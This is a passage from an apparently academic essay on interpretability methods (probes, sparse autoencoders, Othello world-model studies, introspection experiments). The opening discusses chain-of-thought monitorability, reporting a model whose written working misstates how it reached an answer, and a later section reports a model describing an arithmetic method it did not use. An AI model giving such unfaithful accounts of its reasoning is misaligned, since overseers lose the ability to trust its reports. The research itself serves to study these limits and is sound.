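A line of written reasoning may also play a different role from the one it appears to play. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked the answer out by hand as 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, and its features showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to get it. Its written working presented 4 as following from 0.8, although the model had derived 0.8 from 4. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats written reasoning as one more intermediate representation, which a model learns because it helps to produce the output. On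 that view, a word's ordinary meaning doesn't determine its function in the model, and a researcher has to test for that function as she would with a hidden state.

Some newer systems reason in a small number of continuous states instead of words, which leaves no reasoning text for a person to read. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how well a monitor could detect that a model had relied on a hint. Success depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internal states than on whether the model reasoned in words.

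Even models that do write out their reasoning need it less as they improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing anything down when their perplexity after initial training is lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For $N$ tokens to which the model gave probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, it is

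$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture improve the reasoning it does without writing it out. Looping is an obvious candidate because it allows more computation before each word. Hashim cites a report in *The Information*, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI's Astra model uses looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

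draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. These results concern how well models perform, and they leave open how the models do it. A model that answers more questions without writing anything down may be going through more middle steps like "Texas", or it may have learned more shortcuts like the one from Dallas to Austin.

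## What probes and feature dictionaries show about a trained network

To find out whether a language model goes through a middle step such as "Texas", a researcher has to locate that step among thousands of numbers. She can train a probe to detect a property she chose in advance. She can also train a feature dictionary, a second network that breaks the model's activity into recurring patterns, and label the patterns afterwards. Either way, she chooses the tool and the words, so what she finds may reflect her analysis more than the network. Beckmann and colleagues expressed this kind of worry in 2023 with the phrase "representations for the scientist".

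### Are embeddings only for the scientist?

An embedding is the list of activations that an engineer takes from one layer and passes to another program. Beckmann and colleagues point out that an embedding belongs to a single input, such as one photograph, and not to a general property of the data. This is true of the whole list, but if the embeddings of photographs with wheels all lie further along one direction than those of photographs without wheels, that direction is as general as the property of having wheels. A single embedding can therefore carry information about a general property, just as a thermometer's reading at one moment carries information about temperature.

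They add that an embedding doesn't correspond one-to-one to its input, because nobody can perfectly reconstruct the photograph from the embedding alone. Few representations would pass this test. Nobody can reconstruct a town from its street map, and a state that represents "there is a wheel here" should leave out the car's colour.

They also compare networks with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on a tape. The machine's programmer decides what each mark stands for, but nobody decides what hidden units stand for, even when the network runs on an ordinary computer. This argument works only if content has to come from someone's decision, and on Shea's theory training can supply content instead.

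Their conclusion is narrower than their phrase suggests. They say that activations are "hardly representations in the sense of Turing machine symbols", which many people who look for features could accept. Their best point is that even an easily interpreted pattern may represent a property only for the engineer who interprets it. This point doesn't depend on symbols. It is true of only some patterns, so researchers have to test each case.

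Beckmann's position has since changed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes features as internal representations that work somewhat like human concepts. One example is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to produce its output. They also think that training can give a feature the function of standing for the bridge, so that it is an error if the feature activates for something else.

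The experiment shows that the feature can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because the model never reaches such a high value on its own. Beckmann now accepts that some features are representations for the network and not just for the engineer. This is compatible with the old conclusion about symbols, since a direction in a network's activity isn't a discrete token.

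Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, raises a similar doubt about operations. A layer multiplies its input features by a table of weights. One can read this as combining features, as when "Michael" and "Jordan" together activate "Michael Jordan". One can also read it as recalling stored information, as when "Michael Jordan" activates "plays basketball". The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so the difference may lie only in the description. Beckmann suggests measuring how far a single input dominates each output feature $k$:

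$$CR_k=\frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

If the weights into a feature are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio of the largest weight to the sum is 0.9, which suggests recall. If four inputs have equal weights, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests combination. Beckmann leaves open whether the features of trained networks fall into two such groups. If they don't, "recall" may just be a helpful word for the analyst.

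### How much of the answer is the probe's own work

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn to compute a property that the network itself does not compute. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language network, to label each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels instead. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the original task minus its accuracy on the control task.

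| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task equally well, but the large non-linear probe can learn almost any labels, so its success is the weakest evidence that ELMo had sorted words into nouns and verbs. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

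*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that such a score comes entirely from the probe. A probe can memorise a label for "love" only if the network's activity still identifies the word.

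*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. A complicated probe takes more bits to describe, so memorising the labels adds to the count.

Researchers were still adapting control tasks to new problems in 2026. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

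Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the score that some simple part of the input would already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is how much of the gap the probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies and then gave them unfamiliar data. A probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data was less informative, while the representation stayed about as good as before. The ceiling for the score fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between them before the change and 82% after it.

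Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies of language models, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

All these methods improve the evidence about what information a network's activity contains, but they can't show that the network uses that information, as the unused unit $h_2$ in the two-unit network illustrates.

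### A network that plays Othello

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses the information a probe decodes from it involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight grid. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs are then flipped, so a disc's current colour may differ from its colour a few moves earlier.

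Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or any information about a board, and learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. This version had never seen a quarter of the possible games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

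They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes were wrong about as few as 1.7%.

A non-linear probe can do a lot of computing itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. The result from the network with random weights is some evidence against this, because the same type of probe got about 25% of squares wrong even though that network received the same moves. Training evidently made the board much easier to recover.

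Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves that it predicted and legal ones that it missed. The unaltered network's predictions, compared with the same altered boards, contained an average of 2.68 errors. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. These boards are a strict test because the network can't have learned what to do in them from examples.

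### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled black or white. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels.

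A little algebra shows why such a small change could matter so much. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the disc's colour is

$$c=m\,t$$

Suppose the network's activity contains $m$ and $t$ but not their product. A linear probe for colour needs weights that make $w_1m+w_2t+b$ positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The totals for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The totals for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements. A non-linear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$ and recover the colour, but then the probe is converting the network's format into the researcher's terms.

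The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one vector to the activity at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. They could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty", which left 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

The older method, which used the non-linear probe for black and white, was almost as accurate, with 0.12 errors. So we can't tell which vocabulary is right from success in changing the moves. In any single position, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner, so both descriptions predict the same new moves. They differ only across turns, because the vector for "mine" corresponds to black discs when Black moves next and to white discs when White does. No single vector could do this if it stood for a colour.

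The rules of the game also support the description in terms of "mine" and "yours", because a legal move must trap the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour is playing. A network that tracks ownership can therefore use one procedure on every turn, whereas tracking colour would require two procedures or an extra step. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

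Li and colleagues took "black" and "white" from the appearance of the discs, which the network never encountered. Their labels were accurate and their interventions worked, but these terms made the representation seem more complicated than it was. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researcher chose the wrong property. The word "mine" may not be exactly right either. The network predicts moves for both players and owns no discs, so "belongs to whoever moves next" fits the evidence equally well.

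Even good labels can leave out structure. A researcher who trains a separate probe for each square treats "mine on C3" and "mine on C4" as unrelated properties. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, and looks for structure shared by the probes' directions. This bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of whether a network's representations have parts that it can recombine.

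### What later work on Othello added

The early experiments showed that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But interventions on 1,000 late positions still left only 0.112 errors, so the network doesn't stop using the board altogether. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites such findings as evidence that the network combines an internal model of the board with various brittle rules of thumb.

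The training data also matters. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both of Li and colleagues' networks by forcing games off the path the network would have taken. The network trained on random games continued to play almost perfectly, but the one trained on games between experts failed at once. A probe can therefore decode the board from a network that does not track the game reliably.

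Studies of other networks have found similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found very similar board features in them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that researchers have found linear board representations even in single-layer transformers.

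In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. The directions for "mine" and "yours" in this variant were only moderately similar to those in ordinary Othello (about 0.67, where 1 means identical). But when the researchers used the directions from ordinary Othello to edit the network's representation of the board in the variant, the network's moves changed almost as reliably as with the variant's own directions.

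In another test, the two games had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two games were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had represented the two boards with almost the same arrangement of directions, but one arrangement was rotated relative to the other.

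Beckmann and Queloz also mention evidence that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, which would make the representation somewhat like a map. They are cautious because Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the same pattern in a network with random weights. Nobody has yet shown that the trained network uses the arrangement.

### What a feature dictionary minimises

Researchers could probe for the Othello board because they knew that the game had one, but in a language model they often don't know what to look for. They also can't read the units one by one, because a layer seems to hold many more features than it has units. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that each feature has its own direction in the layer's activity and that these directions overlap slightly, so a single unit contributes to many features.

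A sparse autoencoder, the usual kind of feature dictionary, is a network that tries to undo this overlap. It takes a layer's activity $x$ and gives each entry $k$ in its dictionary a strength $f_k$, which can't be negative. It then tries to rebuild the activity by adding up the entries' directions $d_k$, each of length 1. In a simple version, training minimises

$$\Big\|x-\sum_k f_k d_k\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

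The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second part penalises the use of many entries, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The dictionary has far more entries than the layer has units, but only a few should be active for any one input. Researchers then label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which is how they found the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

A layer with two units shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose its activity is (3, 4), the direction (1, 0) stands for "red" and (0, 1) stands for "round". A dictionary can rebuild the activity exactly with 3 of "red" and 4 of "round", for a total strength of 7, or with a single entry in the direction (0.6, 0.8), at a strength of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second. If this activity is common, training will favour an entry for "red and round", even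 if the next layer handles redness and roundness separately, because the formula doesn't include the next layer or the network's output.

The word "feature" makes this gap easy to miss. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single units, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features, and describes dictionary entries as the dominant current meaning. Williams and colleagues add that some researchers use "feature" for the internal vehicle and others for the property it stands for. A dictionary entry is at best a candidate for a vehicle, and its label is a hypothesis about its content.

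### Random weights and repeated runs

A finding from 2025 challenged the idea that dictionaries reveal a network's own features. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automatic procedure could label the resulting dictionary entries about as well as those from trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a clear label can't by itself show that an entry is something the model learned.

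One reply is that a random network still passes on information about its input, as Li and colleagues noted when their probes did better than chance on a random Othello network. If the network's activity differs between texts about bridges and texts about cooking, a dictionary may contain an entry for bridges. That entry can be a real pattern in the activity and have a fitting label, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned to do with it. This explains the finding, but it also means that a fitting label alone doesn't show that the network has learned something. Researchers who rely on labels therefore need a random network for comparison, just as they do with probes.

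Intervening on a feature is a better test of its label. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet changed the model's output in a way that fitted the label. A network with random weights produces nonsense regardless of the intervention, so no feature in its dictionary could pass this test.

In the other study, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries several times on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features across runs. A researcher listing the model's features would therefore get a largely different list from each run.

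One possible reply is Williams and colleagues' view that a network needn't have a single correct division. Two dictionaries may divide the same activity differently, one with separate entries for "red" and "round" and the other with a single entry for "red and round", and both may be useful. This is a good defence of using a dictionary to predict or steer a model, but not of claiming that the model itself uses these particular features, because the model's weights are the same in both runs and only the analysis has changed. Restricting the claim to features that recur across runs wouldn't be conclusive either, because every run minimises the same formula and so may share its bias towards entries like "red and round".

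Researchers can check a dictionary for an Othello network against features they have already confirmed by intervention, which is rarely possible. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a research report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board. Linear probes had read nearly every square correctly, so the dictionaries mostly missed information that was there in a simple form. Chawla and colleagues mention later work that used sparse autoencoders to analyse the network's circuits, so dictionaries have some use here.

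Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that some features don't hold up on new data, and that a specific entry can take over cases that a general one should cover, a problem researchers call absorption. They note that researchers are already proposing solutions. The method is still widely used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists recent work that extends it to language models of a different type.

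### Features that take up little of the activity

A dictionary may also miss a feature because it accounts for little of the variation in the network's activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer depended on a simple weighted sum of the input, and the other on a complicated non-linear function of it. The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs, and its output layer computed both answers from the last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the simple answer accounted for more than 50% of the variation in that layer's activity, and the complicated one for only about 5%.

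Easy features take up more of a network's activity than hard ones, partly because networks tend to learn them first. The gap narrowed when researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated function in several ways and mix them, which spreads the feature thinly over many directions.

Many common methods rest on the assumption that signals that vary more are more important. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which activity varies most, and in this network it showed the easy answer clearly but barely showed the hard one. The same assumption distorts comparisons between networks. A network that computed both answers looked very similar to one that computed only the easy answer, and very different from one that computed only the hard answer.

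The formula for sparse autoencoders relies on a similar assumption, because it measures error in the reconstructed activity. A dictionary with no features for the hard answer could still account for up to 95% of the variation. A probe avoids this problem if the researcher thinks of the right property, but she may not. She could easily find a network's simple features, confirm each by intervention, and still miss half of what the network does.

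Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer's internal states look like noise to anyone without the key, even though it is doing the correct calculation. The example shows that a system can use information that standard methods of analysis would never find, though nobody has suggested that ordinary networks work like this.

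### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A researcher may want to show that a network follows a whole algorithm, rather than look for single features. She translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, uses the translation to change one variable, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' 2025 theorem shows that this test is too easy to pass if she can make the translation as complicated as she likes.

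Suppose a hidden layer has a different state for every input. A researcher can write a table that assigns each state any value she wants for a variable in her algorithm. To "set" the variable to a new value, she looks up a state that leads to the output her algorithm predicts and puts that state into the network. The network then produces the predicted output every time, but only because of her table.

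Sutter and colleagues used a task where a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They trained flexible mappings that matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task at all. So even a successful intervention can be misleading if the mapping behind it is powerful enough.

A researcher who allows any mapping may find an algorithm that isn't there. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This is partly justified, since each layer starts by computing weighted sums of its input. It also explains why the result for "mine" and "yours" was an advance on the non-linear probes. But some of the features a network uses may not be linear, so a researcher who follows this rule may miss part of the algorithm.

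Geiger and colleagues suggest that a good mapping should predict new cases, which is a more promising test because it doesn't require deciding about linearity in advance. *MetaOthello* comes close to such a test. Directions taken from one game still changed the moves correctly in another game with different rules, which a table of old cases could not have done.

### What each kind of evidence allows a researcher to say

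From the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. If a probe decodes a property from new examples, the researcher can say that the activity carries information about it in a form that this probe can read. To add that training put it there, she needs a much lower score from a network with random weights, and she should check what a simple part of the input would already predict. The same goes for a dictionary entry with a clear label.
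2. If a feature turns up again in other runs of the same analysis, she can say that it isn't an accident of one run. If it turns up in networks with different designs, as the Othello board does, she can say that the task tends to produce it. Neither result shows that any of the networks uses the feature.
3. If changing the state changes the output as the label predicts, and the mapping is simple, she can say that the output depends on that state in the cases she tested. Where two labels predict the same change, as "black" and "mine" do in a single position, she can't yet say which is right.
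4. If the intervention also works in new situations where rival labels make different predictions, she can say which label fits better, and has good grounds for calling the state a representation for the network. The ownership of discs in Othello meets this standard for most of the game. To meet Harding's remaining condition, she would also have to find a position that the network has got wrong, correct its internal board, and see whether the illegal move disappears.

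## Whether a network can access its own representations

The Othello network uses its record of the board only to predict the next move. A human player can also describe the position, doubt her memory of it, or explain it to a beginner. In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that ordinary neural networks lack these kinds of abilities. They meant this when they wrote that what such a network has learned is "not yet knowledge to the system".

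To count as knowledge to the network, a representation needs more than a consumer. Later layers of the Othello network already use its representation of the board, but the network would also have to be able to examine that representation and use it for other tasks.

### Redescription

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith drew on Karmiloff-Smith's studies of children. In *Précis of Beyond modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith (1994) proposes that information in a child's mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge to the child, through a process she calls representational redescription. McClelland (2021) gives one of her examples in *Representational Redescription*. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief", and young children use the phrase correctly. Later, a child may start saying "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is wrong but keeps the two meanings apart. Later still,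 the child drops the extra word and talks as before, but Karmiloff-Smith thinks that the child has acquired new representations, which the child can reflect on and use to plan speech. Because the mistake appears after the child has mastered the phrase, Karmiloff-Smith concludes that success rather than failure drives redescription.

In another example, Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, imagines a girl who has a fixed routine for drawing a person. An experimenter asks her to draw a man who doesn't exist. At about five she can leave out a leg, and a year or two later she can swap an arm and a leg. Her routine always produced legs, but at first she couldn't change them separately.

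Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that ordinary networks never progress beyond fixed routines. Their weights mix together everything they have learned about a task, so it is practically impossible to work on one part separately. Training also stops once the network does the task well, whereas a child at that point starts to redescribe what she knows. As a possible remedy, they suggested copying a trained network and removing the copy's least relevant units. The system would keep the original for its old task and use the simpler copy for new ones.

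Abrahamsen found this promising but doubted that the child needs a new representation. The girl already has a concept of a leg and could use it to find the matching part of her routine. This explanation needs fewer representations, but Abrahamsen acknowledges a weakness. A general ability to find the parts of a routine should help with every task at once, while Karmiloff-Smith holds that children go through the phases separately in each area. On either account, the routine can't examine itself, so the child needs some further process that operates on it.

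### Dennett on labels

In his commentary on "The Cognizer's Innards", Dennett asks what one would have to add to a cuckoo chick for it to understand why it pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The popular answer is "symbols", and he thinks this is almost true by definition. The harder problem is where the symbols come from. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith regarded language as a product of the ability to redescribe, but Dennett suggests that this ability may depend on learning a language.

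In Dennett's example, a mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and her child starts repeating the words near the stove without understanding them. The sounds become familiar and call the situation to mind. The child can then produce them elsewhere, and so has something to think about when no stove is present. The child comes to understand the words later. Dennett compares this to searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key and putting a check mark on each one searched. A faint smudge would be a poor mark, because some boxes may already have one. A good label is easy to recognise whatever it means, as a spoken word is. He suggests that a concept is an internal label of this kind, which may have lost its sound.

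Dennett's polar bear has no such labels. Dennett thinks researchers could find out what the bear's "concept" of snow covers, but that the bear itself can't wonder what snow is.

Dennett presents all this as speculation and allows that children may have some innate tendency to label things. He also warns against exaggerating how firmly knowledge is stuck in a network. A pianist who has trained only her hands will probably still find an organ's pedals easier than a beginner would. If so, knowledge can transfer to a new task without the learner examining it, so transfer alone is weak evidence that a network can access its own representations.

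### A network that bets on another network

In *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, Cleeremans (2014) tries to give a network access to its own representations. He argues that a simple network may learn something sophisticated, but that this knowledge will remain "in" the network and not "for" it, because no part of the network has the task of learning about its internal states. He therefore adds a second network to learn about the internal states of the first.

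In one simulation, the first network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9 from the segments of a digital display. The second took the first network's 100 hidden units as input and learned to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong. At the start of training, the first network was right only about 10% of the time, so the second could win about 90% of its bets by always betting low. As the first network improved, the second's success rate fell to the 50% expected from random betting, then rose again as it learned which hidden states went with correct answers. The second network's high score at the start therefore didn't depend on the hidden states, which shows that a system can be right about itself just by relying on what is usually true of it.

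The second network is in effect a probe that is part of the system. Cleeremans notes that researchers probe a trained network in the same way when they study its activity, and he wants the system to do this for itself. His simulation only partly achieves this, because the experimenters supplied the second network with the correct bets, and its own bets did not affect the first network.

McClelland, who heard Karmiloff-Smith make this criticism of his own models in 1987, agrees that standard networks don't explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. In 2020, he and Andrew Lampinen described a system in which a pattern of activity sets the weights of a second network. Another network learned to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and could then do this for other games. The system thus operates on a description of its own knowledge. But McClelland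 points out that Lampinen arranged the redescription, whereas in Karmiloff-Smith's theory the learner redescribes her own knowledge.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Language models have the labels that Dennett's bear lacks, since they learn from public language. But a model's words about itself may not be connected to the states they seem to describe. In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

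The model presumably learned the schoolbook explanation from texts in which people explain addition, but it learned to add in some other way. Its explanation describes a correct method that it did not use. People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions classic experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices, although those reasons demonstrably had not caused the choices.

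The arithmetic example concerns a procedure, and procedures may be especially hard to report. A model that fails to describe how it adds could still be able to report a particular state, such as its estimate of the sum. To test this, researchers need to know what state the model is in before they ask about it.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solves this problem by putting the state there. (Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.) To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity $a_{\text{bread}}$ at one layer in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity $\bar a$ for the same request about other words. Adding the difference to the model's activity $h$ during a new conversation injects the concept:

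$$v=a_{\text{bread}}-\bar a,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. For a trial to count as a success, the model had to answer coherently, report that it detected something, and name the concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, since otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

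When researchers injected concepts for 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Its reports of an injection were therefore much more informative than its reports of none. If researchers inject a concept on half the trials, a model that reports a fifth of injections and gives no false alarms will be right only about 56% of the time when it reports no injection.

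In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it had detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The injected pattern clearly affected what the model wrote, so the state had a consumer, but its report was wrong. Stronger injections often made the model talk about the concept without recognising that anything was unusual. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

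Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can recognise words it did not intend to write. A model might need this ability in normal use, because people sometimes write part of its reply for it, for instance to get around its training. Lindsey forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey injected the "bread" pattern into its activity before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the answer as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model's judgement about its own intention thus depended on its earlier internal states.

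### What the models detect

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small models. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injections raised the preference for "yes" just as much on factual questions whose answer was "no" as on the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey had tested for this in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the objection is much stronger for small models than for large ones.

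*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, versions of Qwen and Llama. At the best layer, Qwen reported 54% of injections and Llama 32%, again with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions that were more similar to the original question. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to report their own. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it detected the feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those settings it reported its own injections more often than it agreed to these other questions, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of real detection in addition to a tendency to agree.

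The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Even at its best layer, each model named the right concept on only about 13% or 14% of trials. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Correct answers are also ambiguous, because adding the "bread" pattern makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

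If a model detects a disturbance and guesses "apple", it has some access to the state of its own activity but not to what that activity represents. A dashboard warning light likewise responds to an engine fault without identifying it.

According to Zou, Sun and colleagues in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results are consistent with a general mechanism for detecting anomalies, and calls for evidence of a separate process that is about the model's first-order processing. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, the dependence is internal, and the report doesn't merely turn the change directly into words. They therefore don't see anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection.

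Zou and colleagues tested this by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asking the model to name the position or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, three models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. One group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers gave the first group its activity from an injection at one position and the later heads their activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the position that matched the later heads' activity. This is good evidence that the reports depend on an internal process with separable parts, but the task didn't require the models to know what the concept was.

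Even the location of a change inside a network may be easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3's internal representation of one of nine sentences and compared how often the model and a linear probe identified the altered sentence. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Before any training, with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%. A strong alteration of this kind leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned anything. A model can learn to report this trace without a general ability to inspect its own processing.

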